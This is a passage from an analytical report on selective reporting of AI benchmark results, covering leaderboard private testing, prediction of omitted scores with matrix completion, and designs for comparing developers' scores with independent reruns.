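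If the variants' true ratings have standard deviation σ_t and the chance errors have standard deviation σ_e, the best of N variants scores about c_N × √(σ_t² + σ_e²) above the average, where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Luck accounts for a share σ_e²/(σ_t² + σ_e²) of this gain, and a truly higher rating accounts for the rest. The table applies this to 27 variants, for which c_N is about 2.0. The value of 20 points for σ_t is an illustration from Singh and colleagues' appendix, not a measurement.

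| True spread of the variants | Votes per variant | Total gain | From luck | From a better variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 0 points | 3,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 20 points | 1,000 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 20 points | 3,000 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

If variants differ this much, Arena is right that most of the gain is real, but there is only a little direct evidence that they do. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, with nine other models between them. Their two identical copies differed by 17 points, or about 1.1 standard errors, and Arena correctly replied that this was within the expected noise. But choosing the highest of several scores takes advantage of this noise, so it can inflate the reported score even when the error bars overlap.

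A "truly higher rating" also means only that Arena's voters prefer the variant. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a custom model optimised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. According to the statement, they then added the publicly downloadable version. An accurate rating for one variant can still mislead people who use another.

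Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, and by June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

### What Arena changed

Private testing was common on the platform. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. In its reply to the paper, Arena said it would mark some scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time. The rule that followed was broader, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Since September 18, 2025, the score of any model that was tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary"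 tag until it has enough post-release votes.

New votes reduce the gain from luck, and they reduce it faster if the old votes are discarded. A rating that combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones keeps 60% of that gain, while a rating based only on the new votes keeps none of it. The gain from choosing a better variant remains in either case.

The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

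Singh and colleagues had asked for a rule that every score be published permanently, including those of private variants, and for a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. The policy includes neither rule. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it lets nobody stop the test, and it publishes the score.

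The preliminary tag could be used to measure the luck. If Arena published separate ratings from votes before and after release, the average drop would estimate how much luck had inflated the first rating. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, each model's drop would have a standard error of about 10 points, so 100 models would be enough to detect an average drop of 4 points. The comparison would not show how many variants a company had tried, or how much it had gained by choosing a better one.

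### The cost in reruns

| Choice | Work needed to see the alternatives | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 169 results for 13 methods on 13 datasets | Anyone with the methods and the data |
| Prompts | 2,718 runs for 6 models on 11 tasks | Anyone with access to the models |
| Private variants | 81,000 ratings for 27 variants, at 3,000 votes each | The operator, with the developer's cooperation |

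The choice of datasets is the easiest to check. Once each method has a result on each dataset, ranking the methods on all 715 sets of four datasets takes only arithmetic. Checking prompts is more expensive because each alternative needs a new run. This was affordable for small embedding models, but it would not be for agent benchmarks that cost thousands of dollars per run. At $3,000 a run, testing forty prompts would cost $120,000 for a single published score.

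The same money would be better spent on one rerun for each of forty published scores. For each score, an outsider would pick one reasonable setup at random, run it, and check whether the published score is higher than the rerun. Without selection, this should happen about 20 times out of 40. If developers had published the best of three tries, it should happen about 30 times, and chance alone would produce 30 or more only about 0.1% of the time. Forty reruns can show whether published scores tend to be too high, but not which ones are.

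An outsider's setup may also be worse than the developer's because the developer knows the model better and may have spent weeks fixing software problems that an outsider has not noticed. Published scores would then beat most reruns even without selective reporting. To guard against this, developers and outsiders could agree on a list of acceptable setups before anyone runs the test.

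## Can omitted benchmark results be inferred from the published ones?

A model's published scores can predict an omitted one, typically to within about 5 points. This is too imprecise to show that a particular omitted score was poor. Predictions for many omitted scores could reveal a pattern of poor results, but only after someone else has run the missing tests.

Rerunning a model, as in the previous section, checks only the scores that its developer chose to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish results only for the benchmarks on which their models do well. The omitted results appear as empty cells in a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

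### Why cells are empty

Most missing scores probably have harmless explanations. A benchmark may be too expensive to run, too old to be informative, or irrelevant to the model's purpose. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Several leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, so it no longer distinguished them, and developers had moved on to harder tests. The missing scores would probably have been good. The paper adds that developers may omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy.

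Statisticians call a value missing at random if its chance of being missing depends only on things we can observe:

P(missing | observed data, score) = P(missing | observed data).

If small companies skip expensive benchmarks, the gaps can satisfy this condition, because we know each company's size and each benchmark's price. The condition fails if a developer runs a benchmark, gets 10 points less than it expected and leaves the score out. We can't tell which of these happened from the matrix alone, because we would need the missing score.

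### Outcome tables in medicine

Medical reviewers have the same difficulty when a trial does not report the outcome they want to analyse. In *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials* (2010), Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues examined 283 Cochrane reviews for the ORBIT project (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials). For each review they drew up a table with trials as rows and outcomes as columns, and marked whether each trial reported each outcome fully, partly or not at all. They then sorted the gaps in the main outcome into nine categories, labelled A to I. The next table shows six of these, with invented counterparts for benchmarks.

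| Category | What the reviewers know | Suspicion | Possible benchmark counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The trial report says only that the result was not significant | High | An announcement says that a model is about as good as its predecessor, without giving a score |
| D | The researchers say they analysed the outcome but give no result | High | A technical report lists the benchmark among those run but gives no score |
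| G | The report does not mention the outcome, but the researchers probably measured it and found nothing significant | High | The developer reported the benchmark for its last three models, and its rivals still do |
| F | The researchers measured the outcome but probably never analysed it | Low | The developer collected the model's answers but probably never graded them |
| H | The researchers probably never measured the outcome | Low | The benchmark is expensive, and this developer has never reported it |
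| I | The researchers clearly did not measure the outcome | None | The benchmark uses images, and the model reads only text |

Kirkham and colleagues could assess 2,486 trials, of which 712 did not fully report the main outcome. They strongly suspected selective reporting in 359 of these 712, about half. Ninety-six of the 283 reviews included at least one such suspect trial, but only 20 reviews mentioned the problem.

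To check their judgements, Kirkham and colleagues wrote to researchers whose reports left it unclear whether they had measured or analysed the outcome. Among 62 trials with usable replies, 8 had left out the outcome because of its result, and Kirkham and colleagues had flagged 7 of them. But they had also flagged 11 of the other 54, so they were apparently wrong about 11 of the 18 trials they flagged, even though they had read the trial reports and knew the field. The true share of correct flags may be higher than 7 in 18, since researchers who withheld a result have a reason not to reply or not to admit it.

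A missing outcome is easier to judge when it comes from the same measurements as a reported one. In a later tutorial, Kirkham and colleagues applied the method to a review of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. Eleven of the twelve trials reported how many patients had at least 50% fewer seizures, but only six fully reported how many had none. Researchers who counted seizures for the first outcome could also work out the second.

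Correcting for the suspicious gaps in reporting made topiramate look somewhat worse. Patients on the drug were estimated to be 3.41 times as likely as other patients to become seizure-free before the correction, and 2.66 times as likely after it. Their estimated risk of nausea and vomiting rose from 1.50 to 1.90 times that of other patients, and the difference between the groups became statistically significant.

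Benchmarks can overlap in the same way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's inventory lists 2,500 questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and 2,158 for its text-only version. A developer that has run the full set could easily calculate the text-only score. Most pairs of benchmarks have no such link, so an outsider has to guess whether the developer ran a benchmark it didn't report.

### Long-context tests at four developers

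Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked the main results tables that four Chinese developers published for their flagship models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of benchmarks that test how well a model handles long texts, including Needle-in-a-Haystack, which asks the model to find a piece of information hidden at different positions in a long text. None of the four tables included any of the seven families, but all four included SWE-Bench and tests of agents that use a browser or a terminal.

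Some of the missing results appeared in less prominent places, for models other than the finished product. DeepSeek reported 51.5% on LongBench-V2 in a table for the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions. Zhipu reported results on Needle-in-a-Haystack and RULER, a related test, for a smaller model that it used to compare design choices.

Zhang and colleagues then ran their own tests on the four models. They placed a mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long text, using 50 problems per condition. When the surrounding text contained worked solutions to other problems and was about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) long, MiMo's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end. The other three models changed by at most 4 points. But when the surrounding text contained unanswered questions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56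 points depending on the model and the length of the text.

The main tables therefore left out a kind of test on which these models can do badly. This doesn't show that any developer hid a poor result. Zhang and colleagues used a new test, so a model that fails it might still do well on Needle-in-a-Haystack or RULER. Those two benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may consider them outdated. Customers who want a programming agent may also care more about SWE-Bench.

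All four developers left out all seven families, which also suggests a shared habit. If developers chose what to publish based on their scores, we would expect the one with the best long-context results to publish them. But all four may have had poor results. To distinguish these explanations, we need to estimate what the missing scores would have been.

### A matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks

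Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed such a method, BenchPress, to save money. Developers run the same benchmarks many times while training a model, and users run more after its release. If a few results predict the rest, both groups can skip some of these runs.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their matrix by starting with a few recent models and collecting every score in the developers' announcements and technical documents. They added any competing models these sources mentioned and repeated the process until no new models appeared. They then filled some gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 the matrix covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) contained a score.

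They merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting matrix has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of its cells. An August 2026 update, filtered the same way, has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of cells filled.

These choices make sense for predicting scores but are less suitable for finding selective reporting. The filter removes benchmarks with fewer than 8 scores, which may include those that most developers avoid. When sources disagreed about a score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave priority to the one in the release announcement, where a developer has the most reason to use a flattering setup. They also say in one passage that about half of the matrix comes from the models' own developers, but in another that about four in five scores do.

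Although some results are missing, two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in scores among models. The first measures general capability, and scores on nearly every benchmark rise with it. The second separates kinds of task, with programming and long texts towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

The 90% figure comes from small blocks of the matrix with no missing cells, such as 42 models on 4 benchmarks or 6 models on 13. With only four benchmarks, the two largest factors would explain at least half of the variation in any data set. Better evidence for two factors comes from hiding known scores and predicting them, because the predictions were most accurate with two factors.

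### How BenchPress fills a cell

BenchPress predicts a missing percentage score in five steps.

1. It converts every known score s into a logit, ln(s/(100 − s)), so that scores near 0% and 100% are no longer squeezed together.
2. It subtracts the benchmark's average logit and divides by the standard deviation. A value of 1 now means one standard deviation above the average model, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.
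3. It averages each model's standardised scores to get the model's general strength, x̄ₘ.
4. It gives each model m two numbers, uₘ₁ and uₘ₂, and each benchmark b two numbers, v_b1 and v_b2. These describe which models do unusually well on which benchmarks. The predicted standardised score is x̂ₘb = x̄ₘ + uₘ₁v_b1 + uₘ₂v_b2.
5. It reverses the first two steps to turn the prediction back into a percentage.

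The full formula also contains an overall average and an average for each benchmark, but the second step sets both to zero.

Step 4 uses alternating least squares. BenchPress looks for the values of u and v that minimise

Σ (xₘb − x̄ₘ − uₘ₁v_b1 − uₘ₂v_b2)² + 0.1 × (the sum of all squared u and v values),

where xₘb is a known standardised score and the first sum runs over the filled cells only. Finding u and v together is difficult, but if we knew the benchmarks' numbers, finding each model's numbers would be an ordinary regression. So the method begins with random numbers for the benchmarks and solves for the models, then holds the models' numbers fixed and solves for the benchmarks. It alternates until the values settle. The second term discourages extreme values, which matters when a model has only 15 scores. BenchPress repeats all this from ten random starting points and averages the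 predictions.

In an invented example, a model has a general strength of 0.80, and a benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.90. General strength alone predicts a logit of 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 1.12, or a score of 75.4%. If the model's two numbers are 0.6 and −0.5 and the benchmark's are 0.3 and 0.8, multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives a correction of 0.18 − 0.40 = −0.22. This lowers the strength term to 0.58 and the predicted logit to 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.92, or a score of 71.5%.

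Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured accuracy by hiding some of each model's known scores at random and predicting them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when using the benchmark's average as the prediction. On the August matrix, the median error was 4.4 points.

The reported figures for newly released models understate the prediction error. With ten known scores per model, the median error was 2.6 points, but this counts the ten known scores as predictions with zero error. Judging omitted results requires the error for the hidden scores alone.

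### From prediction to a test for selective reporting

BenchPress suggests a test for selective reporting, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not design it for that purpose. An analyst would predict the cells that developers left empty, publish the predictions, and wait for third parties to run those benchmarks. For each cell, the difference from the prediction is

dₘb = actual score − predicted score.

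If developers omit results because they are poor, d should on average be lower for omitted cells than for reported ones:

Δ = average d of omitted cells − average d of reported cells.

The analyst needs the reported cells for comparison because third-party scores might be generally lower, for example if outsiders use simpler tools. The actual scores for both reported and omitted cells should therefore come from third parties. The analyst also has to hide each reported cell while predicting it, because otherwise the prediction would be partly based on the score being predicted.

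Third parties must choose which omitted benchmarks to run without considering how well the model is likely to do. If they mainly run benchmarks on which they suspect a weakness, the omitted scores will fall below prediction even if the developer didn't report selectively.

A coarser test would sort whole benchmarks into those that companies report and those they don't, and compare the capability estimated from each group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a way to estimate capability even when models have taken different benchmarks. It uses one number for each model's capability, C, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty D and a slope α:

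score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Sorting whole benchmarks into two groups could miss a developer that reports a benchmark only for the models that do well on it, whereas the test of omitted scores would treat each model separately.

### How many omitted cells are enough?

If prediction errors follow a bell curve, half of them lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. A median error of 4.6 points then implies a standard deviation σ of 4.6/0.6745, or about 6.8 points. The number of independent cells needed to detect an average shortfall of δ points is

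n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)².

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of reaching it. Detecting a shortfall of 2 points requires about 90 omitted cells, and detecting a shortfall of 1 point requires about 365.

| Average shortfall | Omitted cells needed | If σ is 10 points | If there are only as many reported cells as omitted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
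| 4 points | 23 | 49 | 46 |
| 2 points | 91 | 196 | 183 |
| 1 point | 365 | 785 | 730 |

In the first column of results, we assume that we know the average error for reported cells almost exactly. The third column shows the effect of a larger standard deviation. A larger value is likely, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the errors as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large misses are more common than under a bell curve. In the last column, we allow for uncertainty in both groups.

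An average shortfall of 1 or 2 points can reflect much larger shortfalls in a few scores, because harmless omissions lower the average. If one in five omitted scores is 10 points below prediction and the others are on target, the average shortfall is 2 points. If only one in ten is that far below, the average is 1 point.

Detecting a 2-point shortfall would take 91 omitted cells if their errors were independent, or about 1% of the matrix's 8,568 empty cells. But errors for the same model are not independent, because overestimating the model's general strength raises all its predictions. If we test ten omitted cells per model and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 256 cells from 26 models.

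Comparing omitted and reported cells within the same model largely removes this problem, because the shared error affects both groups. With ten omitted and ten reported cells per model, about 15 models would be enough to detect a 2-point shortfall. All the models can also share an error on one benchmark, so the omitted cells should come from many benchmarks.

Better predictions would further reduce the number of cells needed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can estimate in advance which predictions are reliable, and the fifth they rate most reliable has a median error of 1.8 points. With errors that small, 58 independent cells would be enough to detect a 1-point shortfall. However, predictions are most reliable for models and benchmarks with many published scores, which may not be where developers hide poor results.

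Another approach uses a model's individual answers as well as its total scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) represents each model by its answers to whatever questions it has received, and treats two models as close if they give similar answers to similar questions. Combining this with a method based on total scores reduced the average error from 9.6 to 6.9 points on one collection of 16 tasks. Reducing σ by the same 28% would nearly halve the number of cells needed. On a second collection, the error fell only from 10.5 to 10.0 points. The approach also requires individual answers, which most public leaderboards do not provide.

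### Learning from selected scores

The test's main weakness is that BenchPress learns from the scores developers chose to publish. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that classical methods for filling in a matrix assume that cells are missing at random. Selective reporting breaks this assumption.

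Suppose scores on a benchmark vary around the level expected from the models' other results, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If every developer publishes only scores above the expected level, the published scores are on average 0.80 × 5 = 4 points too high. A method fitted to them will also predict scores about 4 points too high. The withheld scores are on average 4 points below the expected level and therefore about 8 points below the prediction, so the test would detect the selection but exaggerate its size.

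Inferring omitted scores from published ones could also cast suspicion on the wrong developer. Suppose a company never ran this benchmark because it was too expensive, while its competitors ran it and hid their poor results, which inflated the prediction. When a third party tests the company's models, they score on average what an unbiased prediction would give, 4 points below the inflated one. The company then appears to have hidden poor results.

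Similarly, if a developer reports only the benchmarks on which a model did best, the model's average is too high, and so are the predictions for its omitted results.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos could hide and predict only published scores, so the median error of 4.6 points does not measure accuracy on omitted ones. A method can predict published scores very accurately and still overestimate the omitted ones by several points.

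One remedy is to train the method on results from organisations that run the benchmarks themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried BenchPress on HELM, a public leaderboard of this kind, using 83 models and 207 benchmarks. About 57% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, and the median error was 2.9 points. The error was lower partly because the scores were easier to predict, as using each benchmark's median already gave an error of 4.1 points. HELM would also be of limited help for benchmarks it does not cover.

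Another remedy is to account for the selection in the prediction method, much as selection models do for published studies. Saha and colleagues trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, to fill in artificial matrices, including some in which a cell's chance of being missing depended on its value. Such training should help if developers omit scores in similar ways, but we can't tell from the published scores alone whether they do.

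### Predictable weaknesses

A developer may also omit a poor score that was predictable. Suppose a company's models have always been weak at reading charts, and third-party scores for its older models show this. BenchPress may then correctly predict 40% for the new model on a chart benchmark where its rivals score 70%. If the company leaves the benchmark out and a third party later measures 40%, the difference from the prediction is zero, so the test detects no selective reporting even though the omission makes the model look better than it is.

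A simpler prediction method would detect this gap but would also raise more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single measure of capability, and its predictions are too low for Anthropic's Claude models on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and too high for several of them on GeoBench, which uses images. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming. If Anthropic left out GeoBench because few of its customers needed it, the missing score would still fall below the prediction. Adding a second factor can correct for this specialisation, but it would also make a deliberately hidden weakness look normal.

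An analyst could test whether developers omit a benchmark more often when their model is likely to rank below its rivals. This would not require new third-party scores. BenchPress puts two models in the right order about 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their scores differ by at least 5 points. But a relation between predicted rank and reporting could have an innocent cause, because a company that builds programming agents will tend both to do well on programming benchmarks and to report them.

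Benchmarks that a developer reported for its previous model but dropped for the new one would be better evidence of selective reporting, especially if its rivals still report them. The developer's customers are unlikely to have changed much between two releases, and a benchmark that is too old for one developer should be too old for the others. If developers drop benchmarks mainly when the new model is likely to fall behind, relevance and age would be much less convincing explanations for the omissions.

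## How could a fair test be run on the score databases that now exist?

The fairest test would compare a developer's score for its own model with an outsider's score for the same model on the same benchmark. Both scores come from the same questions, so the benchmark's difficulty can't account for a gap between them. Public databases now hold more than 200,000 scores but only a few hundred such pairs, and most records describe the evaluation setup too poorly to explain a gap. A convincing study would also have to pay for new runs.

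### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results with a public database that anyone can add to. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and contributors had converted the results from 31 formats.

Each record describes one evaluation run of one model. One field shows whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an outsider. Others hold the sampling settings, the service that ran the model, the standard error and the number of samples used to calculate it.

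Most of the optional fields are empty. With the 31 formats weighted equally, 30% of records give the number of samples and 23% give the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Of all records, 98% do not name the service that ran the model.

The second figure is worse because 71% of the records came through alphaXiv, a website for research preprints, and scores copied from a paper's tables rarely include the settings used. Many of these scores also come from third parties who aren't neutral. An academic who proposes a new method often runs a commercial model as the baseline to beat, and so has a reason to accept a low score for it.

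The database also contains duplicate model names that users have to reconcile. Its list of the 25 most tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) added a layer that merges such names and flags problems with individual scores. In June 2026 the layer covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It marks a score as first-party only if every report of it comes from the model's developer. That label applies to 15.1% of scores on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

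These shares are low because the data come mainly from leaderboards and papers, which outsiders write. Of 401 models with a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 383 have only third-party scores, 6 have only first-party scores and 12 have both. Across the collection, 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark have scores from only one party. Just 180 have both a first-party and a third-party score.

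In those 180 cases, the first-party records contain none of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, while the third-party records contain 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published settings that no contributor copied into the database, so the missing settings do not show that developers withheld them.

Evaluation Cards also flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points if the metric is a percentage. It flagged 94 of the 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had tested the same model on the same metric. The flag does not account for chance, which can easily move a score by 5 points on a 30-question benchmark, and it does not show whose score was higher.

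Some of the largest gaps do not look like inflation by developers. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but neither made the model. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different ones.

### What developers disclose

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on openly downloadable models. In 8 reports, the developers reran the comparison models under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party.

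Two language models read each report, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that every supporting quotation was in the text. No human had checked the coding. The first two models agreed fairly well on these questions, with a kappa between 0.73 and 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, which are probably the least well documented.

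Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve benchmark papers and found that papers on agent benchmarks disclosed less than papers on older tests. Only two papers fully described how they had queried the models. The original SWE-bench paper, for instance, reports that the models always chose the most likely next word, but omits the evaluation date and the software that ran the open model.

### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

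The largest paired comparison is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project at the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). It matched 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, found much closer agreement on GPQA Diamond for leading models released up to 2025.

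| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

The table omits Mistral Large, which Epoch AI also included, because its "reported" score came from another evaluator. Epoch AI tested each gap separately against a standard error of 2 to 3 points, found none significant, and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

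Testing each model separately is a poor way to find a small bias that many developers share. Six of the seven gaps are positive, and their average is 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.4, which is significant in a paired t-test (p = 0.02). Epoch AI's standard errors are too large for this purpose because they include the luck of drawing easy questions, even though the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions. Still, seven models is a very small sample, and nobody planned the paired test before seeing the data.

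SPAR's average may be higher partly because its pairs are less alike. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project grades a pair as gold if the model, benchmark and evaluation method all match, silver if one is uncertain, and bronze if the methods clearly differ. Where the records do not describe the method, a language model judges whether it matched. The project's audit lists 27 methodological problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. The 5.0 points could therefore include much ordinary variation between setups.

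### How honest reporting can produce a gap

An outsider can get a lower score by running the model less well. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI measurements in which changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts the model can matter even more. Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others.

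Most such accidents lower the score. If a server cuts off an answer or returns nothing, the model fails a question it could have solved. These problems tend to be more common with new models, which outsiders are most eager to test. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many of Epoch AI's own scores rose after it improved its method, although the models had not changed.

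Accidents occasionally raise scores too. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the software's later history, including the solutions. Such errors are probably rarer than crashes and truncated answers, which lower scores, so we would expect a positive average gap even if every developer reported honestly.

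Epoch AI gives an example of this difficulty. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Averaging 16 runs largely rules out bad luck on Epoch AI's side. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but cannot confirm this, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

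A better study has to separate the effect of the setup from the effect of choosing which results to report. The following eight steps are one way to do that, and each draws on a strength or weakness of the solar studies.

### Step 1: Define the population of scores

The analyst first chooses which scores to study, such as every benchmark score that 12 developers published in launch announcements and technical reports over one year. An outside evaluator then checks a random sample of these scores, running any test in the sample that no outsider has run before.

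The solar researchers could use only papers that described their tests clearly enough. The 180 existing AI combinations are also a convenience sample, because outsiders tend to run benchmarks that are cheap or popular and may be quicker to check a score that looks suspicious. If agent benchmarks are too expensive to sample at the full rate, the analyst can sample fewer of them and weight each one more heavily.

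### Step 2: Fix exclusions in advance

The suspiciously low errors in the first solar database may come from a mistake with units. The analyst should decide how to handle such values before seeing how they affect the result. A sensible rule is to check every extreme score against its original source, correct copying errors and keep everything else.

Automatic rules are less reliable. SPAR flags gaps more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average. This rule can flag real inflation as an error, and it cannot flag anything on a benchmark with ten or fewer pairs. None of n values can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from their mean, which is 2.8 for ten values. SPAR averages about 13 pairs per benchmark, so some of its benchmarks probably have too few for the rule to work.

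The plan should also cover benchmark runs that leave out some tasks. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks has solved 66.8% of 500 if the missing tasks count as failures. The analyst should score both sides of a comparison on the same 477 tasks.

### Step 3: Code the evaluation setup

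Nguyen and Müsgens recorded each paper's error metric but left it out of their regression, and their list of variables did not include whether a study counted night hours. To avoid similar gaps, the analyst needs to list the setup variables before collecting the scores.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scheme is a good start. It covers the version of the benchmark and grader, the scaffold and tools, the sampling settings, the cost, and the kinds of failure. Each field scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how fully the source describes it. The rules for borderline cases are strict. For example, a software label that its owner can later reassign counts as only partial disclosure.

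That scheme measures how much a source discloses, so the analyst also has to record the actual settings. Two people should do this independently, with the scores hidden. Otherwise they might look harder for a difference in setup when a developer's score seems too high. "Not disclosed" should be a separate category, because developers who leave out their settings may also be more selective about which scores they report.

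### Step 4: Pair the scores

Pairing removes the effect of easy questions, as the solar skill score largely did for easy weather, but it leaves differences between setups. The outsider should therefore run each model twice, once in the developer's setup and once in a common setup. If D is the developer's score, R the outsider's score in the developer's setup and T the outsider's score in the common setup, then

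D − T = (D − R) + (R − T).

If D is 74%, R is 72% and T is 66%, six of the eight points between D and T come from the setup. Those six might reflect good engineering or a setup chosen to flatter the model, and we can't tell which from the paired scores. The other two points could come from luck, from publishing the best of several runs, or from some detail the developer did not disclose.

Following the developer's instructions may not reproduce the same test. When Batzner and colleagues reran parts of the HELM leaderboard, they followed the official instructions, but their run of one benchmark used different examples. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers.

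Stored answers help find the source of such differences. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes re-scoring, which applies a different grading rule to the same answers, from re-generation, which runs the model again with a different prompt or setting. If re-scoring the developer's answers removes the difference, the grading rule caused it.

The models should also be the same age. *GardenBench* runs its tests daily and found that results varied enough from day to day to change the ranking of models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance may have worsened within days because OpenAI changed the model after release. The outsider should test soon after launch, but repeat the runs later in case server problems affected the first ones.

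### Step 5: Allow for related scores

The published solar regressions do not account for the correlation between entries from the same paper, and scores from the same developer are correlated in the same way. With only 12 developers, the simplest remedy is to average the gaps for each developer and analyze the 12 averages.

Pairing also makes it possible to look for the solar pattern again. For each developer, the analyst can fit

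D − R = α + β × s + error,

where s is the standard deviation of the score between repeated runs on a benchmark. If developers publish the best of k runs, β should equal c_k, the expected maximum from the start of the report: 0 for a single run and 1.54 for the best of ten. A score that varies by 3 points between runs would then gain 4.6 points, and one that varies by 0.5 points would gain 0.8. Undisclosed differences in setup that affect all benchmarks about equally end up in α.

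This analysis is similar to the regression of solar errors on test length, except that pairing has already removed most of the difference in difficulty. The result would be misleading if undisclosed details also mattered most in noisy benchmarks, which is plausible for agent benchmarks. Estimating the slope separately for agent benchmarks and question-and-answer tests could reduce this problem.

### Step 6: Run a placebo on rivals' scores

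The first solar database could have shown whether short tests also had low errors for persistence, a baseline that nobody wants to flatter. The AI equivalent is the scores that developers measure for their rivals' models. The analyst compares the two gaps:

excess = (D_own − T_own) − (D_rival − T_rival).

If a developer reports scores 5 points higher than the outsider's for its own models and 4 points higher for rivals' models, most of the 5-point gap probably comes from a setup that raises every model's score.

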